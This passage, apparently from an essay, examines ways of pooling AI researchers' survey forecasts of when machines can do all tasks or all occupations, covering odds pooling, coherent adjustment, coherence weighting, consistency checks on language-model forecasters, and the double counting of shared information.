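The method fails on the survey answers because some are 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the pooled odds zero whatever the other answers are. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If a sample contains both, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, and the result is undefined.

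Answers of 0% or 100% are common. At least half of the people given the occupation wording in the fixed-years format put the chance within ten years at 0%, and at least 15% put it at 0% even within fifty. For retail salespeople, more than a quarter gave 100% within fifty years. The fitted curves add many values indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Computers can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but they round one minus that number to exactly 1, so they round near-certainties to 1 sooner than they round near-impossibilities to 0.

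One remedy is *winsorizing*, which replaces extreme values with less extreme ones, but the result then depends on the limit the analyst picks. Suppose nine people give 20% and a tenth gives 0%. The pooled probability is about 15% if the analyst changes the 0% to 1%, 13% if they change it to 0.1%, and 7% if they change it to one in a million. The survey answers provide no way to tell which of these is right, so Adamczewski rejects the method for a headline figure.

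He does use the geometric mean of odds to show how much information is lost by taking the arithmetic mean of probabilities. For the survey's answers on tasks and occupations, the arithmetic mean gives roughly the same curve as raising every probability below 10% to 10%, lowering every probability above 90% to 90%, and then taking the geometric mean of odds. He finds this hard to defend, since the organisers asked half of the respondents for dates at 10% and 90%. But his objection holds only if one accepts the geometric mean as the standard.

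People disagree about whether to believe the extreme answers. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of the respondents have curves that reach 100% by 2103. A commenter in *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, an online discussion of the reanalysis, wrote that such people do not seem to be real experts. Another thought that 0% could mean a very small chance, but that nobody would write 100% to mean 90%, so these respondents must be overconfident.

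However, the survey did not ask about 2103, so those values come from the fitted curves. If someone gives 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, the gamma curve for those answers reaches 98% by 2103, although the person was never asked about a chance above 90%. Somewhat earlier answers would give a figure that rounds to 100%. Part of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from extending the curves beyond the last answer. The 0% answers in the fixed-years format do not depend on a curve, although some may be rounded.

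The analyst can avoid the problem by averaging within each wording first and applying the geometric mean only to the two resulting curves. Around 2050, the odds are 1 for tasks and 0.25 for occupations. The square root of their product is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 33%, compared with 35% for the linear pool. Around 2113, the geometric mean gives 67% and the linear pool gives 65%. So once there is one curve per wording, the choice between these two methods makes little difference. How the analyst combines the people within each group and how much weight each wording gets matter much more.

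### One published figure or two

Adamczewski's main argument for a single figure is that readers will remember only one number anyway. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the task result, and one gave both. He argues that the organisers let readers choose the date that suits them by printing two.

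Seven articles are a small sample, and they were not chosen at random because they come from the top of Google's ranking. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of articles that cite only the task date could be anything from 42% to almost 100%. However, Portfolio's more recent article on the fourth round also emphasizes the task date. It gives that date for all four rounds and focuses on how much closer it has become, but gives the occupation date only for the latest round.

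Readers may prefer the task date as much because of how the organisers presented it as because of their own preconceptions. The organisers published the 2022 task date before they had analysed the occupation answers. When they warned about its bias, they compared it with an "overall estimate" from the survey, so the idea of a combined figure is older than Adamczewski's reanalysis. The task date also comes first in the abstract of the 2023 results. Changing the order or putting both dates in one sentence would be a much smaller change than pooling the answers, but nobody has tested whether it would be enough to counter the preference.

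A pooled date may also not stop selective quotation. Adamczewski wants the separate results to remain available, so an author who prefers 2047 could still cite it. A third number might just give authors more choice. Comparing how later papers cite surveys with and without a pooled headline date would test this.

Printing both dates, however, does not prevent misunderstanding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives both 2047 and 2116 in its summary and still misreads the later date as a forecast of deployment. This suggests that a short definition beside each date would help. A pooled date would have avoided that mistake, but readers would not have known that there was a difference to explain.

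He also argues that anyone who objects to merging the wordings should object to the organisers' merging of the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which give very different dates too.

Pooling formats is only partly comparable to pooling wordings. Both formats ask about the same milestone, defined the same way, so any difference between them must come from how people answer. Different wordings may define different milestones, in which case there is no single correct date for the average to approach. Someone can therefore consistently accept pooling formats and reject pooling wordings. But the comparison does point to a weakness in the usual presentation, since readers who see only the headline date of 2047 can't tell that one format gave 2040 and the other 2057. If hiding a large gap is a reason not to pool wordings, it is also a reason to print the results for each format.

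Critics can object that nobody answered the question a single figure is meant to address. Adamczewski suggests describing that question as "when it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations", but each researcher considered either tasks or occupations, not both. He concedes that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because no expert gave a probability for 2048 or 2103. He replies that science constantly aggregates things that are partly alike and partly different.

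The reply is partly right. A consumer price index is useful even though it combines bread, rent and train fares into a basket that no household buys. But statisticians base its weights on what households spend, and the equal weights in the pooled forecast have no comparable basis. If everyone in a country spent 90% of their income on rent, an index that gave rent and bread equal weight would be misleading. So the objection is weaker against pooling itself than against presenting one particular weighting as the experts' view.

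Taken literally, "all tasks or occupations" refers to whichever milestone machines reach first, and the chance of that must be at least as high as the chance of either milestone alone. With the mean forecasts, it would be at least 50% around 2050, but the equal linear pool gives 35%, and Adamczewski's median gives 20% for 2048. A reader who took "or" literally would therefore mistake the pooled figure for the chance that machines reach at least one of the milestones.

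A further objection is that a single figure hides the gap between the wordings, which is one of the survey's most striking results. Adamczewski proposes showing the range of opinion around the pooled curve. For 2103, the middle half of the answers runs from 25% to 100%. This range is more informative than a bare date, but it doesn't reveal the gap, because it looks the same whether opinions differ within each group or mainly between the two. Drawing a thin line for each wording behind the pooled curve would show the gap.

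The most practical objection is that many decisions depend on only one of the milestones. Suppose a federation of trade unions wants to know when machines could replace the last of its members, and will start an expensive hardship fund if the chance by 2050 is above 30%. The forecast for all occupations is about 20%, so the federation should wait, but the equal linear pool's 35% would lead it to start the fund. A company that cares about every task and will act if the chance is above 40% should act, because its relevant forecast is 50%, but the pooled forecast would lead it to wait.

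Adamczewski would reply that such readers can look up the separate results, but his main argument assumes that most people will see only the headline. In that case, the federation may never learn that the milestone it cares about has its own date. If readers do consult the details, a single headline is less necessary. Pooling is most useful to readers who have no particular decision in mind, or who need a date for a phrase that somebody else left vague.

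A pooled forecast can be useful to them as long as its weight is visible, so that others can substitute their own. Adamczewski's advice to report two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, is worth following with or without pooling, because a single median year doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. The two milestones can also be reported separately in a short sentence: AI researchers' average forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by 2116.

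Adamczewski wrote in his reanalysis that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. The code can produce separate or pooled results, so using it does not commit the organisers to either. Portfolio's account of the fourth round still gives separate dates for the two wordings, 2042 and 2098, and no pooled date.

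## Pooling answers to different but logically linked questions

*Coherent adjustment* keeps a separate probability for each milestone and changes the stated probabilities only as much as needed to make them logically consistent. A linear pool merges the two milestones into one, while reporting both dates leaves any contradiction between them unresolved.

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the method in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). The analyst collects all of a group's probabilities for related events and finds the closest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind the method "the principle of minimal mutilation".

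### The nearest coherent pair

Around 2050 the average forecasts are 50% for tasks and 20% for occupations. Let *t* and *o* be the adjusted probabilities. If the task milestone implies the occupation milestone, a coherent pair must have *t* ≤ *o*, and the method picks the pair that minimises

(t − 0.5)² + (o − 0.2)².

The stated pair breaks the rule, and moving the two figures past the point where they meet would only add to the change, so the nearest coherent pair has *t* = *o*. The sum of squared changes is then smallest at 35%, halfway between the stated figures. Each figure moves by 15 points, so the sum is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

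The equal linear pool also gives 35% for 2050. The task forecast is higher at every date the published figures cover, so adjusting the two forecasts year by year reproduces the whole pooled curve, which reaches 50% around 2080.

The adjustment also has a guarantee that an ordinary average lacks. Each forecast's score is its squared error, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the implication holds, there are three possible outcomes.

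| Milestones reached by 2050 | Error of 50% and 20% | Error of 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |
| Occupations only | 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 | 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545 |
| Both | 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |

The total error falls in every case, so we know before the outcome that the adjusted pair will score better. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues prove the same for any set of logically linked events in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. The reason is geometric. If we plot each pair of probabilities as a point, the coherent pairs fill a triangle whose corners are the three possible outcomes. Moving a point from outside the triangle to the nearest point on its edge brings it closer to all three corners.

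The guarantee covers only the total error. If machines reach neither milestone by 2050, the adjustment will have reduced the task forecast's error from 0.25 to 0.1225 but raised the occupation forecast's error from 0.04 to 0.1225. A trade union that cares only about occupations would then have done better with the original 20%.

### How the assumed relation decides the result

The table omits the outcome in which machines can do every task but not every occupation, because the implication rules it out. But if a "task" is only a bounded piece of work, that outcome could happen, in which case the adjustment would raise the total error from 0.29 to 0.545.

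Now suppose the implication runs the other way, because machines that can do a whole job must be able to do each of its tasks and also combine them. Then a coherent pair must have *o* ≤ *t*. The stated 50% and 20% already satisfy this, so the nearest coherent pair is the stated pair.

| Assumed relation | Coherent if | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestones are equivalent | t = o | 35% | 35% |
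| Tasks imply occupations | t ≤ o | 35% | 35% |
| Occupations imply tasks | o ≤ t | 50% | 20% |
| Neither implies the other | any pair | 50% | 20% |

All four rows use the same forecasts and distance measure, so whether the gap disappears depends only on the assumed relation. The analyst has to get that relation from the definitions because the forecasts don't contain it.

The choice of distance matters far less. Predd and colleagues note that similar guarantees hold for a wide class of other measures, including logarithmic ones. One of these gives 33% for both milestones, the same as the geometric mean of odds.

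Someone who is unsure what "task" means can average the results under both readings, weighting each by its probability. With a 60% chance that the word includes whole jobs and a 40% chance that it doesn't, the forecast for tasks is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 50% = 41%, and the forecast for occupations is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 20% = 29%. The gap between the two forecasts shrinks from 30 points to 12.

### From two averages to thousands of answers

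The worked example gives each wording the same weight. Osherson and Vardi's rule instead counts every single answer. Predd and colleagues show that this amounts to averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the squared change in each average by the number of answers behind it. With 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, the merged figure is

(1,714 × 50% + 774 × 20%) / 2,488 ≈ 41%.

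This is six points higher only because the organisers put the task question to more people. The sampling error in both averages is tiny compared with the gap between them, so the larger group's extra precision is little reason to give it more weight. Equal weights are easier to defend here.

The method can handle people who answer only some of the questions, as everyone in this survey did. Predd and colleagues give an example with three individually coherent judges. Alice gives event *p* 75% and event *q* 20%. Bob gives *p* 60% and "*p* and *q*" 40%. Chris gives both *q* and "*p* and *q*" 0%. The averages are 10% for *q* and 20% for "*p* and *q*", which is impossible. This happens because different people with different views answered each question. That is very unlikely to explain the incoherence in the survey, which randomly assigned people to large groups.

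If everyone answered both questions, the analyst could adjust each person's answers to make them consistent and then average them, or average first and then adjust. The order sometimes makes no difference, as in an example from *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017). Amira gives a flu pandemic in 2019 a 50% chance and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Each person's two figures should add up to 100%. Adjusting first gives 70% and 30% for Amira and 30% and 70% for Benito, for an average of 50% for each outcome. Averaging first gives 35% for each outcome, which the adjustment also raises to 50%.

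When one milestone implies another, it can matter whether you adjust the answers for coherence before or after averaging them. Suppose tasks imply occupations, so the probability for tasks can't be higher. One researcher gives tasks 60% and occupations 20%, which is incoherent, and another gives tasks 20% and occupations 60%. Averaging first gives 40% for both, which needs no adjustment. Adjusting the first researcher's answers to 40% and 40% before averaging gives 30% for tasks and 50% for occupations. Averaging first hides her mistake because the second researcher's answers offset it, so I would adjust each person's answers first if the aim is to correct individual oversights.

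### Tests on forecasts with known outcomes

People's probabilities for linked events are rarely coherent. In Osherson, Lane and colleagues' *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, college students estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events. None gave a coherent set of answers, but there were coherent sets close to their estimates.

Osherson and Vardi tested their method on forecasts by 47 business students at Rice University about ten stocks in the third quarter of 2000. Each student judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as "*p* and *q*" or "*p* or not *q*". According to Predd and colleagues, correcting each student's incoherence made the forecasts more accurate, and adjusting the whole panel's forecasts together improved them further.

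Adjusting a large panel exactly is usually impractical, and Osherson and Vardi's approximate program took hours. Predd and colleagues divided the problem into groups of at most three linked events, such as *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", and adjusted one group after another until the figures settled. Their program dealt with the 1,598 different events in the stock forecasts in about ten seconds. They ran it on five sets of forecasts, with these average squared errors:

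| Forecasts | People | Unadjusted | Each person adjusted | Simple average | Panel adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

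Panel adjustment had the lowest error every time, though for the second basketball game it beat the simple average by only 0.005. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The unadjusted forecasts about stocks and Houston were worse than that, and the adjusted stock forecasts were barely better. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving overconfident answers towards 50%.

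Another measure of accuracy is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. On this measure, however, adjusting the whole panel did worse than adjusting each person separately in four of the five sets. The mathematical guarantee applies to squared error and doesn't extend to every measure of accuracy.

*Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy* reports a larger gain. The researchers made each intelligence analyst's answers coherent and then averaged them, and the two steps together reduced the average absolute error of the analysts' probabilities by 61%.

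The logical relations in the five sets of forecasts were certain. "*p* and *q*" cannot be true unless *p* is, whatever *p* and *q* stand for. But the link between tasks and occupations depends on what respondents meant by "task". These successes are therefore good evidence that the arithmetic works, but not good evidence for applying it to the survey.

### Giving coherent people more weight

The size of the adjustment may also show whose forecasts to trust. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measure a person's incoherence, ι, as the distance between the stated and the adjusted probabilities:

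ι = √(Σ (stated − adjusted)²).

One formula in the comparison gives each person the weight e^(−βι), where ι measures how incoherent that person's answers are and the analyst chooses β. When β is zero, everyone counts equally. The larger β is, the more the result depends on the most coherent people.

They reanalysed two experiments in which 58 psychology students rated four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the first man on the moon, the statements were that it was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. Suppose a student gives Armstrong 70%, Aldrin 20%, and "one of the two" 60%. The first two figures add up to 90%, which is 30 points more than the third. The nearest coherent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%, so ι is √(3 × 0.1²), or about 0.17. With β at 10, this student's weight is about 0.18, and a perfectly coherent student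 would count more than five times as much.

Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), report that adjusting forecasts and weighting people in this way improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Wang and colleagues, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people. Adjusting the forecasts and weighting people by two measures of their likely credibility produced significantly more accurate forecasts than adjusting alone.

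Weighting people by their coherence improves accuracy less reliably than adjusting their answers to be coherent. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) reports an experiment in which the adjustment always improved accuracy. The gain from weighting varied with the method and was smaller on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights. Collins and colleagues found that coherence on one task predicted accuracy on another only to a limited extent, and that weights strongly favouring coherent people sometimes made the result worse.

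Nobody can weight the survey's respondents by how consistent their answers about tasks and occupations are, because each person saw only one of the two wordings. But respondents who saw the occupation wording also forecast individual occupations. Researchers could check the published answers for people who gave full automation of labor a higher chance by some year than the automation of surgery, which would be incoherent because full automation includes surgery.

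Weighting respondents by coherence could favour people who entered a row of zeros over those who tried to distinguish between surgeons and truck drivers. A respondent who gives every occupation a 0% chance within ten years is coherent, however little thought went into the answers, and answers of 0% were common.

### Consistency checks on language models

Coherence is an especially appealing test when the true answers are years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used it to evaluate AI systems that make forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated sets of logically related questions, asked a model each question separately, and measured how far the answers departed from the rules of probability.

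Their main measure is the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell bets at the survey's averages, and reaching the task milestone implies reaching the occupation milestone. A trader can sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if machines reach the task milestone by 2050, and buy for 20 cents one that pays $1 if they reach the occupation milestone by then. If the trader has to pay out on the task ticket, the occupation ticket also pays $1, so the trader keeps at least 30 cents whatever happens.

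In the market that Paleka and colleagues use, prices move as the trader buys and sells, so the certain profit is smaller. For probabilities of 50% and 20%, it is about 0.105. They count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Giving the only two candidates in an election chances that add up to 110% would produce a profit of roughly 0.01.

The tests applied ten kinds of check to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. The table shows four of these checks. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting websites, and the second is for questions based on news articles. A positive correlation means models with more violations also tended to make less accurate forecasts.

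| Check | Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

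The paraphrase check corresponds to treating the survey's wordings as equivalent, and the consequence check corresponds to assuming that one wording implies the other. Neither check reliably predicted accuracy, especially on the news questions. Checks on conditional probabilities predicted it much better. The failure rates are of historical interest because AI companies have replaced all of these models. The correlations come from a small selection of forecasters.

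Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, adjusted the answers so that a bettor could not make a guaranteed profit from inconsistencies among them, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the system more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts.

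This is consistent with the guarantee for coherent adjustment, which covers the total error over all the linked questions. The system returned only one of the adjusted answers, which could have become less accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks without knowing anything, such as by answering 50% to every question.

### Bridging questions

The survey's organisers could learn how respondents relate the two milestones by asking a *bridging question* about how long after one milestone the other would follow. For example, they could ask, "Suppose machines become able to do every task in a certain year. How many years later will they be able to do every occupation?"

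The answers turn a forecast for tasks into a forecast for occupations. If the length of the delay has nothing to do with when the task milestone arrives, then

P(occupations by year y) = Σ P(delay of d years) × P(tasks by year y − d).

Suppose respondents gave a 40% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a forty-year delay, and a 30% chance of a delay of a century or more. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the task forecast reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 52% for 2051 and 61% for 2070. The chance of the occupation milestone would then be

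by 2051: 0.4 × 52% ≈ 21%

by 2110: 0.4 × 80% + 0.3 × 61% ≈ 50%.

A forty-year delay contributes nothing by 2051, because machines would have had to reach the task milestone by 2011. These results almost match the survey's occupation forecast, which reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. If real respondents answered the bridging question like this, the gap between the wordings would reflect their beliefs about machines, but if nearly all of them expected no delay, it would be an effect of the questionnaire.

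A fixed delay could not link the two forecasts, because the occupation forecast reaches 20% twenty years after the task forecast does but reaches 50% sixty-three years after. Respondents must either be very unsure of the delay or expect a longer one if the task milestone comes late.

A bridging question that asks "how many years later" suggests that the occupations milestone comes after the tasks milestone, but the literal definitions suggest that it comes first or at the same time. The organisers should ask which milestone will come first, with "at the same time" as an option, and then ask about the interval.

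A simpler version concerns a single year: "If machines can do every task by 2050, how likely is it that they can also do every occupation by then?" Anyone who accepts that the first implies the second should answer 100%. But if one person held the survey's average beliefs, a 50% chance for tasks and 20% for occupations, their answer could be at most 40%, which is 20% divided by 50%. The question asks for a conditional probability, and among the language models, consistency on conditional probabilities was most closely related to accuracy.

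AI Impacts' 2023 question about machines becoming vastly better than humans at all professions was a kind of bridging question. The median answer was a 60% chance of this happening within thirty years of the task milestone. Given an even chance of that milestone by 2047, the chance of vastly better machines by 2077 should be at least 0.5 × 60% = 30%. It should be somewhat higher, since the task milestone could arrive after 2047 and the further step could take less than thirty years.

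A straight line through the occupation forecast gives about 33% for 2077. Apart from the condition on cost, being vastly better at every profession is harder than being better at every occupation, so it should be clearly less likely, but the figures show almost no such difference. Still, the task forecast is about 64% for 2077, and accounting for the delay that respondents expect after the task milestone brings it much closer to the occupation forecast. The comparison is rough, because it combines a median with averages and assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the date.

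### Nested milestones

Milestones are *nested* when each includes the one before it, such as machines that can do half of all tasks, 90% of them, and all of them. This order follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on whether an occupation is made of tasks. The probability of reaching the milestone by a given year must not rise as the share of tasks grows.

If the answers break this rule, adjusting them to be coherent is uncontroversial. Suppose three random groups give an 80% chance that machines can do half of all tasks by 2050, a 40% chance for 90% of tasks, and a 50% chance for all tasks. The last two figures are in the wrong order, so the nearest coherent set changes both to 45% and leaves the 80% unchanged.

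Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked about two such milestones in a survey begun in 2019. They asked 289 researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also had 49 participants from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI answer its question about "every task" again. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2060 for more than 90% of tasks and in 2076 for every task.

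The order is coherent, but the 16-year gap is not a good estimate of how long the last tenth of tasks will take. The groups were not random halves of one sample, and the smaller one had only 49 people. Only the question about every task included the condition that science continues without major disruption. In 2016, the same 49 people gave a date of 2062, while all respondents together gave 2058 by the same calculation, so the 49 may already have been slightly more cautious than their colleagues.

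Nesting also casts doubt on one of the survey's main conclusions. Zhang and colleagues compare the 2016 forecast of 2058 with the 2019 forecast of 2060 and infer that opinion was stable. But the 2016 question was about every task, while the 2019 question was about more than 90% of them, an easier milestone. If opinion had not changed, the 2019 forecast should have been earlier than the 2016 one. Researchers may have become more cautious, as the shift among the 49 from 2062 to 2076 also suggests, although it was not statistically significant. Or they may have paid little attention to the difference between "every" and "more than 90%".

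A percentage of tasks is also imprecise. Suppose a nurse spends six hours of a shift on twenty short tasks, such as taking temperatures, and two hours calming a frightened patient. If machines can do only the short tasks, they can do 95% of the nurse's tasks, which take up 75% of the hours. Survey designers would have to specify whether the percentage refers to tasks, hours or wages, and preferably give a fixed list of tasks.

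The organisers could then ask random groups about 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of tasks, and other groups about the same percentages of occupations. If the two wordings gave similar dates up to 99% but very different ones at 100%, the gap would come from a few exceptionally hard occupations. If the dates were already decades apart at 50%, respondents would have to think ordinary jobs are much harder to automate than the tasks they contain.

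## How the same information comes to be counted twice

Two surveys of the same researchers in the same month may together provide little more evidence than one. Counting their shared information twice when pooling forecasts can cause three errors. *False precision* makes the result look more certain than it is. *Repeated updating* moves the forecast too far. *Hidden weighting* pulls it towards whichever question supplied the most answers. These errors need different remedies, so fixing one may not fix the others.

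### False precision

Suppose two forecasts of a milestone's date each have a typical error of 10 years. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of about 7.1 years. But if both forecasters have read the same papers and share the same blind spots, their errors may have a correlation of 0.8. The average then has a typical error of about 9.5 years, so adding the second forecast reduces the error by only about half a year, compared with about three years if the errors were independent.

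More generally, let *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of *m* independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Two wordings with ρ = 0.8 are therefore worth 2/1.8, or about 1.1 independent sources. The table shows how little a larger number helps.

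| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,714 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

If forecasts' errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent forecasts approaches 1/ρ as the number of forecasts *n* grows, but never exceeds it. The error they share remains however many people answer. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined this ceiling in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

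The correlation in the formula, ρ, is between errors, meaning distances from the truth, so it can't be estimated from one survey. If every researcher's date were 20 years too late, the answers would have the same spread as if they were centered on the correct date. Estimating ρ requires many past questions with known outcomes. The 0.8 used for the two wordings is only an illustration, and the true value could be lower if the wordings bias people in opposite directions.

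There is some evidence that forecasters share errors. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. Systems could do it by 2024 at the latest. The review concludes that ChatGPT's success surprised these researchers as much as it surprised everyone else.

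Survey reports usually print a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. This interval shows how much the curve might have changed if the survey had reached other researchers from the same population. It leaves out any error that the whole population shares. In the caption to their forecast curves, Grace and colleagues warn that the interval is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because the researchers' views had converged. Adamczewski adds that an interval wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

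Agreement within a survey can also mislead. The task forecast of 24 years and the 19-year projection from past progress in respondents' own areas come from the same people. A researcher who overrates recent progress will probably give an early date on both questions, so agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups.

### Repeated updating

Now suppose someone thinks a milestone is as likely as not to arrive by 2050, and then reads two forecasts that both put the chance at 70%. A 70% chance corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If each forecaster also began at even odds, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who treats the forecasts as independent multiplies twice:

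1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 84%.

That is correct if the forecasters relied on unrelated evidence. But if both based their figures on the same technical report, the second forecast adds no new information and the right answer is 70%.

The error can grow as forecasts circulate. If the reader publishes the 84%, the next person finds three forecasts, of 70%, 70% and 84%. Multiplying their odds gives 97%, although nobody has learned anything new since the first report.

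One forecaster in *broad timelines*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, tries to prevent such "deference cascades" by usually publishing probabilities closer to their own view than to the one they hold after considering other people's opinions. The forecaster concedes that the separation is imperfect, because their own view grew out of conversations with many people. Still, a reader who combines forecasts of this kind is less likely to count the same opinion twice.

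Averaging prevents repeated updating. The average of two forecasts of 70% is 70%, and so is the average of two hundred, because the weights in a linear pool add up to one. Taking the geometric mean of odds also prevents it, because two forecasts with odds of 7/3 have a geometric mean of √(7/3 × 7/3) = 7/3.

Averaging can still lead to false precision. Someone who averages ten copies of one forecast gets the same figure but may trust it as if ten people had reached it separately. Copies also give too much weight to the evidence they repeat. If nine forecasts of 70% all repeat one report and a tenth, based on different evidence, is 20%, the plain average is 65%. Giving the two bodies of evidence equal weight would make it 45%.

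### Hidden weighting

If an analyst pools the 2023 survey's 1,714 answers about tasks with its 774 answers about occupations, the tasks question gets 69% of the weight only because the organisers put it to more people.

With the same straight-line approximation as for the equal linear pool, the merged forecast reaches 50% around 2070, about ten years earlier than with equal weights. If the organisers had swapped the group sizes, the same opinions would have given a date in the early 2090s.

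Hidden weights can also create false trends. The mixture has been fairly stable so far, since merging all the answers would have given the question about tasks 73% of the weight in 2016 and 70% in 2022. But if a later round split its respondents evenly between the wordings, the merged date would move about a decade later even if nobody had changed their mind.

Adamczewski's resampling of the occupation answers corrects the weights but adds no information. The balanced data set has 3,428 entries, although only 2,488 answers exist, and in one respect it is worth less than the original. Survey statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with

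(Σw)² / Σw²,

where *w* is the weight of each answer. With a weight of 1 for each task answer and about 2.21 for each occupation answer, this comes to roughly 2,130. The balanced forecast is about as precise as one from 2,130 equally weighted answers, assuming both groups' answers vary equally. A program that took all 3,428 entries for real people would print a confidence interval about a fifth too narrow.

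Adamczewski avoids this mistake in his charts by dropping the confidence interval and shading the middle half of the individual curves instead. Copying answers doesn't change the spread of opinion. Researchers who want a confidence interval can resample people from the original groups of 1,714 and 774, calculate each wording's average, combine the averages with equal weight, and repeat this a few thousand times. The variation between repetitions reflects the number of people who actually answered.

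### Weighting in two stages

A more general remedy is to choose the weights in two stages. The analyst first divides the weight among the *readings*, the different things that "AI can do all human work" might mean. The second stage divides each reading's share among the people who answered about it, or among the questions that express it. In symbols,

P = Σ w_r × P_r,

where w_r is the weight of reading *r* and P_r is the average forecast within it.

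With equal weights on tasks and occupations, each task answer gets 0.029% of the total weight and each occupation answer gets 0.065%. If another thousand people answered the task question, P for tasks would become more precise, but tasks would still get half the weight.

The method works for collections of questions too. Suppose a website lists four forecasts of AGI by 2040. Three of the questions cover only work done on a computer, and each has a forecast of 60%. The fourth also requires a capable robot and has a forecast of 20%. The plain average is 50%, while averaging within each reading of AGI and then across the two readings gives 40%. If the website adds another computer-work question with a forecast of 60%, the two-stage average stays at 40%, but the plain average rises to 52% although nobody has learned anything about AI.

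If the same fifty enthusiasts answered all three computer-work questions, those questions are nearly copies of one another and should share a single weight in the second stage before the analyst compares them with a question that other people answered. The first stage can also go wrong if the analyst treats every small difference in definition as a new reading, because each reading then contains only one question and the result is the plain average again. The analyst has to judge which differences matter, and readers can check that judgement only if they can see the groups and the weights.

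### A dashboard that combines three platforms

Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that combines AGI forecasts from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, Manifold, where they bet with play money, and Kalshi, where they bet with real money. On 23 May 2026 the combined median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043.

Readers need to know how a figure like this weights its sources before they rely on it. If the three platforms count equally, each gets a third of the weight. If each question counts equally and Metaculus supplies two of the four, Metaculus gets half. If each participant counts equally, the result may depend almost entirely on the most popular site. The two Metaculus questions define AGI differently, so the weighting also determines how much an easier milestone counts relative to a harder one.

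The platforms overlap in at least two ways. The same person can forecast on all of them, and forecasters on one can see the current figures on the others. A trader who sees that Kalshi's price is far from the Metaculus forecast may bet on the difference, which moves the two closer without any new evidence about AI. The platforms therefore agree partly because their forecasters watch each other.

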